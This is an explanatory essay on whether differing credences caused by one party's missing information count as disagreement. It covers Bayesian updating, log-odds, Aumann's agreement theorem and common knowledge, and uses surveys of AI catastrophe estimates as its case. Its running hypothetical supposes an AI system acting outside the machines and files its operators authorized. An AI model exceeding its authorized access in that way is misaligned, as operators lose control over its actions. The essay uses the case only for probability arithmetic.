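# Does it count as disagreement about AI risk when one side lacks information the other has?

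## The question, an example and the terms it needs

People who study artificial intelligence give very different probabilities that it will cause a catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two computer scientists: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Most readers would call this a disagreement, but it is less clear that the word applies when two people give different probabilities because one knows something the other does not. Philosophers, economists and writers on AI risk have defined disagreement in several ways, and whether this case counts depends on the definition.

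### Ana and Ben

Suppose a company is about to test a new AI system. The operators have authorized the system to use certain machines and files, and Ana and Ben each think there is a 10% chance that it will act outside that scope during the test. Ana then reads an evaluation report on the system. Such a report is six times as likely if the system will go outside its scope as if it will not, so Ana raises her estimate to 40%. Ben has not heard of the report and stays at 10%.

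Do Ana and Ben disagree?

Ana and Ben will give different numbers if asked for the probability, which seems to show that they disagree. But neither has made a mistake, because Ana responded appropriately to her evidence and Ben had nothing to respond to. They have never discussed the matter, and one email with an attachment would probably lead them to agree.

The question came up in a thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The original poster had been talking with somebody who hoped to reduce disagreements about AI safety by using Aumann's agreement theorem, a 1976 result about people who start from the same probabilities and know each other's conclusions. The poster thought the theorem works well in much of ordinary life, wanted to find out why it doesn't work for AI safety, and asked readers to post their disagreements as test cases. One commenter suggested that so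 many people think the theorem hardly ever applies because, in everyday speech, people don't call it a disagreement when one person knows something the other doesn't, whereas under Aumann's theorem it is one. The commenter gave the example of asking a teammate where to find the installer for an obscure program. The teammate knew and the commenter didn't, so under the wider definition they disagreed until the teammate answered.

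The remark about everyday speech seems about right. The remark about the theorem needs checking against the original paper, because the result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) depends on what the two people know about each other's probabilities, and Ben does not even know that Ana has looked into the question.

### The terms, with Ana's numbers

A *credence* is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Ana's credence that the system will go outside its scope is now 0.4, or 40%. Her *prior* is the credence she had before she took the report into account (10%), and her *posterior* is her credence afterwards (40%). Both terms are relative to a given body of evidence, so when a second report arrives, Ana's 40% will be her prior for that one. Having a prior doesn't mean she knew nothing at the start, since her 10% may already rest on years of reading about similar systems.

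How far should the report move her? That depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say that evaluators write a report like this about 60% of the systems that later go outside their scope, and about 10% of the systems that do not. Dividing 60 by 10 gives the likelihood ratio of 6. Now picture 1,000 systems that look to Ana, before she opens the report, just like the one in front of her. By her prior, 100 of them will go outside their scope and 900 will not. The evaluators write the worrying report about 60 of the 100 and about 90 of the 900. Once Ana has read it, she knows that her system is among those 150, and 60 out of 150 is 40%. (Only the ratio matters. If evaluators wrote such reports about 6% and 1% of the systems, she would end up in the same place.)

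The calculation is quicker with *odds*, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 10% is odds of 1:9. The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out along with its relatives, is that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 6=\frac{6}{9}$$

Odds of 6:9 mean 6 chances out of 15, which is 40% again. The report multiplies the odds by six. Multiplying the probability by six instead is an easy mistake, and gives 60%. If Ana had started at 50%, or 1:1, the same report would have taken her to 6:1, about 86%.

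*Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p). On this scale evidence adds up instead of multiplying. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a tutorial on an online mathematics site, uses logarithms to base 2 and counts in bits, so doubling the odds adds one bit. Ana starts at −3.2 bits, the report adds 2.6, and she finishes at −0.6. Suppose she then finds a second report, as strong as the first and independent of it (given whether the system will go outside its scope, the first report doesn't change the probability of the second). She adds another 2.6 bits and reaches +2.0, which is odds of 4:1, or 80%. Her probability has gone from 10% to 40% to 80%, which makes the second report look stronger than the first, but in log-odds both steps are 2.6 bits.

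The scale also matters for the small probabilities common in discussions of catastrophe. Arbital points out that on the ordinary probability scale, 1 in 100 is about as far from 1 in a million as 11% is from 10%. In log-odds, the first gap is more than 13 bits and the second is about 0.15 bits. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance and someone who thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance are less than one percentage point apart, but moving either of them to the other's position would take a great deal of evidence.

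The meaning of "disagreement" is in dispute, so neutral terms are useful. Two people have a *belief difference* when they have different credences in the same claim, whatever the cause. They have an *information gap* when one of them has relevant evidence that the other lacks. Ana and Ben have both. Their belief difference is 30 percentage points, or 2.6 bits, which is exactly the strength of the report. The information gap accounts for all of it because, in the example, they have a *common prior*, meaning that they would have the same credences if they had the same evidence.

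That is a large assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a long debate about which priors a reasonable person may have. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, meaning roughly one whose probabilities don't contradict one another. Objective Bayesians also require a prior to be free of bias, which they take to mean spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. The economist John Harsanyi took the position furthest from the subjective Bayesians, arguing, as Aumann reports, that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. On his view, every pair of rational people resembles Ana and Ben, whereas subjective Bayesians allow that two people could read all the same pages and still be far apart without either being at fault.

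Ben's position also differs from *unawareness*, which is never having considered a claim and so having no probability for it. Ben has considered whether the system will go outside its scope, and he puts the probability at 10%.

A fact is *common knowledge* between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. If Ana and Ben told each other their credences and each trusted the other's word, those credences would be common knowledge by Aumann's account.

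### Four answers

In the broadest sense, any difference in belief is a disagreement, so Ana (40%) and Ben (10%) disagree. The LessWrong glossary defines disagreement this way. Davis, in *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World*, applies the definition to two people at a bus stop. One knows only that a bus comes every half hour, while the other has just checked the schedule and expects the bus in six minutes. Davis counts this as a disagreement, though he grants that the two might never notice it as one, because a single question and answer would resolve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) also uses the word for any difference in confidence because that is convenient, but calls the usage "slightly artificial".

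On this definition, it doesn't matter that Ana and Ben have never spoken. *Interworld Disagreement*, a paper on whether people in different possible worlds can disagree, separates the state of disagreement from the activity of disagreeing. The activity requires the parties to interact, but two people can be in the state without knowing that the other exists, so Ana and Ben could be in it.

Others would take a narrower view and count a difference in belief as a disagreement only when it is common knowledge. On this view Ana and Ben do not disagree yet, because Ben has no idea that anyone is at 40%. The view owes its appeal to the literature on Aumann's theorem. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, conclude from the theorem that people who meet its conditions "cannot knowingly disagree", and much of that claim depends on the word "knowingly". But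 the narrower view does not follow directly from the theorem. *Agreeing to Agree*, a later paper in the same line of work, uses "disagree" to mean only that two people's posteriors differ, and reserves "agreeing" for their common knowledge of those posteriors. On that reading, common knowledge turns disagreeing into *agreeing to disagree*, and "disagree" by itself is as broad as the commenter on LessWrong took it to be.

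We can also leave the numbers aside and ask whether Ana and Ben hold conflicting beliefs. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most straightforward sense, two people disagree when one believes a claim and the other disbelieves it or suspends judgement on it. Whether Ana and Ben disagree in this sense depends on which beliefs we take their probabilities to express, and on how strong the report is. Both think that the system will probably stay within its scope, and both would say no if asked for a yes or a no, so they do not seem to disagree. But it could also be said that Ana, at 40%, has no settled belief either way while Ben, at 10%, disbelieves the claim, in which case they do disagree. If the report had come with a likelihood ratio of 20, Ana would be at 69%, and the conflict would be plain.

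*Disagreement, Credences, and Outright Belief* also starts from conflict but reaches a broader definition. In it, Palmira proposes that two people disagree if and only if the conditions that would make one person's attitude accurate would thereby make the other's inaccurate. The definition is meant to cover credences as well as yes-or-no beliefs. In one test case, Marc has a credence of 0.6 that it is raining in Barcelona, and Lucy has a credence of 0.9. Like Ana and Ben, they lean the same way, but Palmira still counts them as disagreeing, though less than two people with credences of 0.1 and 0.9 would. Palmira thinks intuitions may reasonably differ about whether people with credences of 0.25 and 0.26 disagree.

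In the last answer, Ana sends Ben the report before anyone decides. On this view, disagreement is the *remaining difference*, the difference in belief that is left after both sides have shared their evidence and arguments. If Ben reads the report as Ana did, his odds also go from 1:9 to 6:9, or 40%. No difference remains, so they never disagreed, and Ben only lacked the report. But Ben might know these evaluators and think they write worrying reports about harmless systems half as often as about dangerous ones, which gives the report a likelihood ratio of 2. Then his odds become 2:9, about 18%, while Ana stays at 40%. They now disagree about how strong the report is as evidence.

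Differences that remain after people share their evidence are the ones that have puzzled philosophers. *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly 2006) opens with John Michell's remark that people "drawing from the same limited stock of evidence" arrived at entirely different conclusions about who wrote Shakespeare's plays. Counting only such differences as disagreement makes disagreement hard to observe. If Ana never sends the report, nobody can tell from the 40% and 10% estimates alone whether a difference would remain once both people had read it.

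### Why a survey reader needs to choose

A survey of AI risk estimates mostly collects answers without the evidence behind them. Suppose the example includes a third person, Cara, who started out much more doubtful than the others, at odds of 1:54, a little under 2%. She has read the same report as Ana and agrees that its likelihood ratio is 6. Her odds are now 6:54, or 1:9, so her credence is 10%. The survey would record 10% for both Cara and Ben, and 40% for Ana. But Ben would move to 40% as soon as he read the report, while Cara has already read it and remains at 10%.

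| Person | Prior | Has read the report | Answer in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | yes | 40% |
| Ben | 10% | no | 10% |
| Cara | just under 2% | yes | 10% |

How much these three people disagree depends on what counts as disagreement. If any difference in belief counts, Ana disagrees equally with Ben and Cara. If the difference has to be common knowledge, there is no disagreement, because the respondents filled in the survey separately and don't know each other's answers. If only conflicting yes-or-no beliefs count, there may also be none, because all three answers are below 50%. If disagreement is the difference that remains after they share their information, Ana disagrees with Cara but not with Ben, which a reader couldn't tell from the last column.

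The choice also affects what a reader would do about the spread. Circulating the report is enough to bring Ben and Ana together, but circulating it again won't help with Cara, who needs an argument about where to start. It is seldom obvious whether a real respondent is like Ben or like Cara. Field found that, among 111 AI experts, the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. They may be people who would worry more if they had read more, but it could equally be that people who already think the risk is small see little reason to learn the vocabulary.

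## The view that any difference in probability is a disagreement

In *Aumann-agreement is common* (2023), the LessWrong user tailcalled makes the fullest case for the broadest definition of disagreement, which counts any difference in probability. tailcalled thinks people find Aumann's theorem hard to believe because the disagreements that come to mind are those that last for years.

### A holiday in Norway

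The examples come from a holiday that tailcalled took. The travellers did not know when the ferry to Oslo sailed, but the ferry company did, so on this view they disagreed with the company about the timetable until they read the times on a website. Later they visited a museum about an adventurer who had built a raft and taken it out on the ocean, and learned that someone on board had fallen into the water and needed rescuing. On this view, they had disagreed with the museum about that too until they read about it.

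In the third example, travellers believed that a train to Bergen would run because the rail company's website offered tickets. A storm had damaged the track, but the website kept offering seats until the last moment. The travellers found out only because they told somebody their plan, expecting to be believed, and that person told them the line had flooded.

In each case, one side knew something the other did not, and the difference vanished once someone shared the fact. The train example should be the most persuasive to a reader who doubts the definition. For a short while, one party expected the train to run and the other expected it not to, only because one of them had heard about the flood. Most people would still call that a disagreement, so an information gap can't by itself stop a difference from being one.

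tailcalled argues that people should give way this quickly because the opinion of an honest and rational person is evidence. If such a person's probability is above their prior, they must have seen something that raised it. Suppose Ben knows that Ana also started at 10%, and hears only that she is now at 40%. Her odds have gone from 1:9 to 6:9, so whatever she read had a likelihood ratio of 6. Ben has no other evidence, so he should go to 40% as well, without reading the report himself. This is *deference*, adopting another person's credence without having their evidence. It saves a great deal of work, since the travellers could have checked very little of what they learned in Norway for themselves. It also passes on mistakes, as it did when they believed the rail company's website.

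### Why nobody calls these disagreements

It still sounds odd to say that a tourist disagrees with a museum, which tailcalled attributes to a selection effect. When people trust each other, such a difference ends when one tells the other what they know. In politics, people have conflicting goals, and each side may suspect that the other cares more about gaining power than about informing anyone, so differences can last for decades. We form our idea of disagreement from the differences that last, so the word comes to suggest a difference of opinion between people who don't trust each other.

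An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose someone has twenty short differences with people each day, each lasting a minute, and one new long difference each month, lasting two years. In a month they have about 600 short differences and start one long one. But if you ask them at a random moment what they disagree with people about, they will have about 24 long differences to report, and the chance that a short one is under way is a little over 1%.

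The argument has persuaded some readers. One reviewer of *Aumann-agreement is common* had thought that rational people would agree and that, since people mostly don't, most of them are irrational. After reading the post, the reviewer saw agreement as normal and lasting disagreement as the exception.

This explanation of why the word sounds wrong in the museum seems to fit both memory and usage, but it is weaker as an argument about what the word means. tailcalled allows that "disagreement" may now even mean the lasting differences. If it does, the tourists did not disagree with the museum, regardless of how the word came to have that meaning.

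A difference can also last without distrust. In *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World*, Davis goes further than tailcalled and infers from the persistence of typical disagreements that at least one side is behaving as if it had some goal other than the truth, whether through bias or lying. A commenter there gives more ordinary causes. People may not have shared all their evidence yet, sharing it may not be worth the time, or some of it may be secret. These information gaps can last for years between people who trust each other completely. An AI company employee who isn't free to talk about an unreleased model has such a gap with most of the outside world.

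Whether one message can settle a question also depends on the kind of fact involved. tailcalled notes that many of the things the travellers learned were promises, past events or general truths like those in a physics textbook. Somebody was in a position to know most of these, and a ferry company even decides its own timetable. Nobody is in a position to know whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so we should not expect one message to settle that question as it settled the ferry times.

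Still, the selection argument is a useful warning about surveys. A public dispute that has gone on for years has persisted through a lot of discussion, while most survey answers haven't been tested that way. A reader who treats the spread of survey answers like a long-running dispute will overestimate how much of it would remain after discussion.

### Two strangers who may be dating

tailcalled also makes a claim about ignorance. Take two people picked at random and the statement "Marv Elsher is dating Abrielle Levine". Someone who has heard of neither should give it a very low probability, because most people are not dating each other. If there is a Marv and he is dating Abrielle, he gives it a very high one. So Marv and the stranger disagree, and tailcalled thinks that almost all differences in probability are like this, since the world is full of local facts that most people know nothing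 about.

Someone with evidence against the statement could give the same low number as the stranger. According to tailcalled, the Bayesian framework does not fundamentally distinguish the two cases. In a footnote, tailcalled grants that the two people reached their numbers in different ways, but holds that the probability distribution does not store that difference.

This is true of a single probability. To see what it leaves out, we need to separate three states that tailcalled's discussion runs together.

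Before reading the names, the stranger was unaware of the statement and so had no credence in it. The tourists presumably had no credence about anyone falling off a raft. Strictly speaking, there is no difference in probability when one of the probabilities doesn't exist, so the case tailcalled treats as typical falls outside tailcalled's own definition. We could repair the definition by giving unaware people the credence they would have if asked. That is a reasonable convention, but it describes people who have heard the question and are therefore no longer unaware.

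Once the stranger has read the names, they have a low credence that the two people are dating. They know that most pairs of people aren't dating, but they have no evidence about this pair.

Marv's sister might also have a low credence, but hers is based on evidence, because he told her yesterday that he was single. If a colleague then says that Marv and Abrielle are a couple, the stranger will probably believe it, since people rarely invent such things about two named individuals. But the sister will wonder whether the colleague has confused Marv with someone else.

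Consider the AI system from Ana's example again, this time setting her report aside. Suppose Ben's 10% is little more than a guess, held about as firmly as if he had watched ten trial runs and seen the system go outside its scope in one. Dora is also at 10%, but she has actually watched a hundred runs, and the system went outside its scope in ten. Eli has never considered that a system might do this. Evaluators now publish five more runs, and the system went outside its scope in all of them. Ben adds these to his imaginary ten and gets 6 out of 15, or 40%, while Dora gets 15 out of 105, or about 14%.

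| Person | State before the new results | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli | has never considered the claim | none | depends on where he decides to start |
| Ben | a guess worth ten runs | 10% | 40% |
| Dora | has watched a hundred runs | 10% | 14% |

The same results have a likelihood ratio of 6 for Ben and 1.5 for Dora, because the strength of evidence depends on what a person already knows. Eli has no prior odds to multiply, so he has to decide how probable he would have found the claim before he saw the results. Because he has already seen them, it is hard to avoid counting them twice. A commenter on Davis's essay describes a related problem, which is that people spread their credence over the hypotheses they have heard of or thought up, and somebody else may have a better one.

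If a researcher had asked each of them for one number beforehand, Ben and Dora would both have said 10%, and Eli might have said the same if required to answer. On the broad view, they all agree. Yet seeing the results would change Ben's estimate a lot and Dora's hardly at all, and nobody could have predicted that from their answers.

### Belief and plausibility

For this reason, Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, wants experts to give more than one number. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, uses the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three sides, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. You know of only one star among the six sides, so your evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls the *Belief*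 in a star. Two sides are certainly not stars. The other four could be, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you saw them all, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the probability.

Lohn writes such a state as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, Lohn divides the first number by the sum of the first two. Ben might then be [0.01, 0.09, 0.90] and Dora [0.09, 0.81, 0.10]. Both have a probability of 10%, but Ben's Plausibility is 91% and Dora's is 19%, so a researcher could tell them apart. Eli would presumably be [0, 0, 1], which yields no probability because the formula divides zero by zero. That seems fair for someone who has no credence. But a person who had thought hard about the question and found no evidence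 either way would also be [0, 0, 1], so these numbers don't distinguish being unaware of a question from having no evidence about it.

The method can change what a large difference in probability seems to be about. Lohn takes two groups from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, skeptics who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group who put it at 25%. Written as Belief in catastrophe, Belief against it, and uncertainty, the skeptics' view could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Their probabilities would then differ by a factor of 250 even though their Belief in catastrophe was identical. They would disagree about the case against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility but, based on the arguments the groups gave, expects that their Beliefs in catastrophe differed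 too. A single probability from each group isn't enough to tell. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

A Bayesian can reply that probabilities are enough to express this difference. Ben and Dora have the same credence in one claim but different credences in others. Suppose they were asked, before the new results, how likely the system is to go outside its scope on a second run if it does so on the first. Ben would answer 18% (2 out of 11) and Dora just under 11% (11 out of 101). So their probabilities do reflect the difference, and tailcalled's footnote goes too far. Someone who counts every difference in probability as a disagreement can add that Ben and Dora disagree about the second run.

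*Ap distribution* (2024), a post about an idea of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, has a general way of writing this down. A person's credence in a claim A is an average over the credences that unlimited further evidence might lead them to:

$$P(A)=\int_0^1 p\,f(p)\,dp$$

Here f(p) is how likely the person thinks they are to end up at p. The average is 10% for both Ben and Dora, but the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points for Ben and 3 for Dora. One new piece of evidence can move a person's estimate a long way only if they have little evidence already. A researcher who asked for even a rough estimate of this spread would learn much of what Lohn wants to know.

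The Bayesian can also challenge Lohn's choice of prior. In a footnote, Lohn equates ignorance with a prior of 50%, which would be a bizarre starting point for whether two strangers are dating. The prior matters most when an analyst combines opinions. Lohn considers two independent experts at 15% and 20%, both with no ignorance, and combines their estimates by a standard method called Dempster's rule. The result is 4.2%, because both experts are below 50% and so count as having evidence against catastrophe. If they had started at 10%, like Ana and Ben, both would have evidence *for* it, and Bayes' rule would give a combined figure of 28%. Another method, Yager's rule, treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn concedes that having several methods with such varied results is an important shortcoming.

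Not everyone accepts that a reasonable person must have a precise number, or even a precise spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that it is sometimes rational to make no determinate probability judgement. He had in mind people who are clear about what they think, and who may see that any particular number would be arbitrary given their evidence. If Ben took that position, he would have no probability to compare with Ana's 40%, and we would need to extend the broad definition before we could use it to decide whether they disagree.

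### Is it Aumann's theorem at all?

The commenters on tailcalled's post mostly object to the use of Aumann's name, not to the definition. One says that the Norwegian examples are an easy special case, because one party's information contains the other's. The ferry company knows everything the travellers know about the timetable and more, so they can copy its belief. Reaching agreement is harder when each person has different evidence and the right answer is one that neither had at the start. In a second version of Davis's bus-stop example, two people have read different schedules. One expects the bus in six minutes and the other in twenty. When they compare schedules, they conclude that one is out of date, and both end up with most of their credence divided between six and twenty minutes. Disputes about AI risk are probably more often like this than like the ferry example. If Ana and Dora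 met, each would have evidence the other lacked, one from reading a report and the other from watching a hundred runs.

Another commenter points out that in most of the examples information flows one way, one side updates only once, and nothing is common knowledge. Aumann proved his result for people whose posteriors are common knowledge, and those of a tourist reading a website are not. The commenter thinks a simpler principle explains most of the examples: if you believe someone has seen nearly strictly better evidence than you have, you move very close to their probability.

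Another complaint is that using the name of Aumann's theorem for everyday trust makes that trust sound more rigorous than it is. People can agree for bad reasons, and groups share many arbitrary beliefs, so agreement alone is no evidence that people reached it rationally. tailcalled asks what practical mistake anyone would make by treating the holiday examples as cases of the theorem. The discussion then moves on to religion and infants' trust in their parents without settling the question.

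In reply to the point about common knowledge, tailcalled says that the original theorem does need it, but that the post is about a family of theorems with different assumptions and similar results. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982), for example, showed that two people can start without common knowledge and still reach agreement by repeatedly telling each other their current probabilities, in a finite but sometimes large number of steps. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* found that the conversation can be of reasonable length.

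The answer tailcalled gives about common knowledge at the start is good, but it doesn't address the common prior, which these results still assume. Cara differs from Ana only in her prior, so they could repeatedly tell each other "10%" and "40%" without either learning anything that gave her a reason to change her estimate.

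## The view that a disagreement must be common knowledge

Some writers build common knowledge into the definition of disagreement. An economist writing on the Effective Altruism Forum counts two people as disagreeing about a claim only when they give it different probabilities and it is common knowledge whose probability is higher. He admits this is stricter than ordinary usage. You may disagree with Donald Trump about something in the ordinary sense, but under this definition you don't if he has no idea what you think about it.

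His main example is about the weather. Jack and Jill start with the same probability of rain tomorrow, and it is common knowledge that both interpret forecasts perfectly. Jack looks at his phone and Jill doesn't. For illustration, suppose both began at 30%, and that reading the forecast raises a person's credence to 75% a quarter of the time and lowers it to 15% the rest of the time. Once Jack has looked, it is common knowledge that his credence differs from Jill's, since he can't still be at 30%. But Jill doesn't know whether to raise or lower her own credence. Her best guess at Jack's new credence is a quarter of 75% plus three quarters of 15%, which is 30%, so she stays at 30%.

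This is why the definition mentions whose credence is higher. Without that clause, Jack and Jill would count as disagreeing as soon as he read the forecast, although they differ only because he has information she lacks. If Jill then sees Jack reach for an umbrella, she learns that his credence in rain is higher than hers and can raise her own.

### What Aumann proved

The definition matters because of Aumann's theorem, which says that if two people have a common prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Aumann published this "with some diffidence" because he thought the mathematics trivial once the framework was in place.

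In the framework, a *state* is a complete description of how things might be, including what each person has learned. Each person's information divides the states into groups called *cells*, and this division is the person's *partition*. A person learns which of their cells contains the true state but can't tell the states inside that cell apart. So Ana knows a fact if it holds in every state of the cell that contains the true state.

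To find what is common knowledge, we start with Ana's cell that contains the true state. We add every one of Ben's cells that overlaps it, then every one of Ana's cells that overlaps the enlarged set, and continue alternating until there are no new states to add. The resulting set, M, contains the states Ana can't rule out, the states that for all she knows Ben can't rule out, and so on. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds at every state in M. Repeating this from every other state produces a partition called the *meet*, which is the finest partition that is at least as coarse as both Ana's and Ben's. M is the cell of the meet that contains the true state.

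Now suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's posterior for an event A is a and that Ben's is b. Ana's posterior must then be a throughout M. By construction, M consists of whole cells of Ana's, which we can call C₁, C₂ and so on, and these don't overlap. In each of them, A has a share a of the probability, so we can add them up:

$$P(A\cap M)=\sum_j P(A\cap C_j)=\sum_j a\,P(C_j)=a\,P(M)$$

Dividing by P(M) gives P(A|M) = a. M also consists of whole cells of Ben's, so the same addition over his cells gives P(A|M) = b. Therefore a equals b. This argument requires a common prior because both sums use the same P.

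Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey*, illustrate the reasoning with a detective. If she would arrest the butler whatever blood type the laboratory found in a stain, she should arrest him without waiting for the result. Likewise, if Ana would be at a in each of her cells in M, someone who knew only that the true state was in M should be at a too. By the same argument, if Ben would be at b in each of his cells in M, that person should be at b.

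They also retell a story that Aumann credited to the economist Bacharach. Alice and Bob learned at the same police school to draw the same conclusions from the same clues. Their chief has them investigate a murder separately. On the last night they meet and tell each other whom they plan to arrest, but not why. If their final choices are common knowledge when they part, they will arrest the same person, even though neither has heard any of the other's clues. The theorem is surprising because Alice and Bob have exchanged so little. Agreement would be no surprise if they had compared all their clues, and a commenter on *Aumann-agreement is common* doubts that anyone needs Aumann's theorem to understand that case.

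### When only the direction is common knowledge

People who argue about AI often don't know each other's exact probabilities, but they usually know who is more worried. We can extend the proof to cover this. Write a(ω) and b(ω) for Ana's and Ben's posteriors in state ω. These may now vary from cell to cell within M. But the probability of A in M is still the average of its probabilities in the parts of M, weighted by how likely each part is. That holds whether we cut M into Ana's cells or Ben's:

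$$\sum_{\omega\in M}P(\omega\mid M)\,a(\omega)=P(A\mid M)=\sum_{\omega\in M}P(\omega\mid M)\,b(\omega)$$

If Ana's posterior were higher than Ben's in every state of M, her average would be higher too. The averages are equal, so it can't be common knowledge that Ana's posterior is higher. So two people who meet the theorem's conditions never disagree under the economist's definition.

Two related results apply when people know only roughly what the other believes. Bonanno and Nehring report that it can't be common knowledge that one person's expectation of some quantity is at least a certain number while the other's is below it. It follows that two people who care only about their average winnings can't have common knowledge that both expect to profit from betting against each other. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*,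 show that if it is common knowledge that each person's credence lies in a certain range, the ranges must overlap. So Ana and Ben couldn't have common knowledge that her credence is between 30% and 50% and his is between 5% and 15%.

Two people can still have common knowledge that their expectations differ if it isn't common knowledge whose is higher, as the case of Jack and Jill showed. Bonanno and Nehring give a simpler version in a footnote. One person knows that a quantity is 1 or 3, with equal chances, and so expects 2. The other knows which it is. It is common knowledge that the second person's expectation isn't 2, and the theorem allows this. *Aumann Agreement*, an introduction for readers of LessWrong, claims that Bayesians can never have common knowledge during a conversation that they will disagree. That is true only if disagreeing means that a particular one of them will have the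 higher credence, rather than just that their credences will differ.

### Two people who know each other's numbers

Common knowledge requires more than both people knowing both numbers. Aumann showed this with a four-state example, but the point is easier to follow with a die.

Someone rolls a fair four-sided die out of sight. Ana and Ben want to know whether it landed on either 1 or 4. The roller tells Ana whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and tells Ben whether it is a 4. Each knows in advance what kind of information the other will get. The die lands on 1.

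| Die | Ana hears | Ana's credence in "1 or 4" | Ben hears | Ben's credence in "1 or 4" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (true)** | low | 1/2 | not a 4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | low | 1/2 | not a 4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | high | 1/2 | not a 4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | high | 1/2 | a 4 | 1 |

Ana's credence is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Ben knows Ana's credence, because it would be 1/2 whatever the roller told her. Ana knows Ben's too, because she has heard that the number is low and so knows that he has heard it isn't a 4.

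But Ben can't rule out a 3. If the number were 3, Ana would have heard "high", and she wouldn't know whether Ben was at 1/3 or at 1. So Ben doesn't know that Ana knows his credence. When we build M, Ana's cell brings in 2, Ben's brings in 3, and Ana's other cell brings in 4, which makes M the whole die. Ana's credence averages 1/2 over the four states, and so does Ben's, since he is at 1/3 in three of them and at 1 in the other. They share a prior, neither has made a mistake, and each knows the other's number. They can still hold different credences, because it isn't common knowledge that they do. (If they began announcing their credences in turn, they could learn from the announcements, but so far nobody has spoken.)

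By the economist's standard, Ana and Ben don't disagree, even though they both know that her estimate is higher. Most people would probably say that they do disagree, which is awkward for the definition. The standard picks out the cases in which a difference is puzzling. That gives economists a reason to use it, but not much reason to think it captures the ordinary meaning of "disagree".

In *What is a disagreement you have around AI safety*, the LessWrong thread with the story about the installer, the commenter held that one person's knowing something the other doesn't is a disagreement by the theorem's own definition. That is correct if a disagreement is any difference between posteriors, but the theorem excludes such a difference only when it is common knowledge whose posterior is higher. Suppose the installer could be in any of ten places. The commenter gives each place 10%, while the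 teammate gives one place 100% and the other nine 0%. It is common knowledge that they differ, but not who gives any particular place the higher probability. Two ideal Bayesians could remain in that position for as long as nobody asked. Aumann divided the states into separate partitions so that people could know different things, and he stressed that their posteriors may rest on quite different information.

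### A lasting public difference over AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, publicly disagree about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. The economist reports that when somebody points this out, people sometimes reply that they can simply trust Yudkowsky, because Zuckerberg has engaged much less with the arguments. On this account, the two men are like Ana and Ben, only one of whom has read the report.

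He thinks the reply fails because the two men could agree without learning everything the other knows. If it were common knowledge that they had the same prior and both updated by Bayes' rule, each would treat the other's credence as evidence, whether Yudkowsky's high one or Zuckerberg's low one, and one or both would move until they agreed. They haven't, so one of these conditions must be false. They may have different priors, or one of them may be handling the evidence badly, or each may merely suspect this of the other.

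An onlooker who dismisses Zuckerberg as uninformed is therefore ignoring some of the evidence. Zuckerberg presumably knows that someone who has thought about the question for decades is very worried, and he is still not persuaded. Crediting Yudkowsky with more expertise gives his worry more weight, but it also makes Zuckerberg's lack of persuasion more significant. The economist draws a comparison with Sikh scholars, who presumably know the arguments for and against Sikhism better than most people do. They should still learn something from how many people found Sikhism too implausible to look into, since that was most of the world.

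Appeals to better methods have the same problem. People in the effective altruism movement use prediction markets and calibration training more than others do, and academics point to peer review. If everyone could see that one of these methods was better, outsiders would defer to the people who use it. They don't, and we still need to explain why.

If an AI company employee can't discuss an unreleased model but makes their credence public, outsiders who trust that credence can adopt it without seeing the model. Under these assumptions, a publicly known difference in credence can't last, even if the information gap does. The economist similarly writes in a comment under his essay that a persistent public disagreement still needs an explanation even when both people have secret information.

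Ana and Ben are in this position if she tells him she is at 40%, he replies that he is staying at 10%, and each believes the other. The unread report can no longer fully explain their difference, because Ben could have deferred to her.

### How an information gap can widen a disagreement

It would be just as wrong to conclude that a public disagreement has nothing to do with information. The economist calls this the opposite mistake and gives an example in which people differ in both priors and information.

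Half of a population are skeptics about some claim, with a prior of 1/3, and half are enthusiasts, with a prior of 1/2. This split is common knowledge, as is the fact that everyone reasons correctly. A researcher looks into the claim. Everyone agrees beforehand that her research has a 1/10 chance of justifying raising one's credence by 1/6, a 1/10 chance of justifying lowering it by 1/6, and an 8/10 chance of finding nothing useful. Afterwards she announces that her credence is 1/2.

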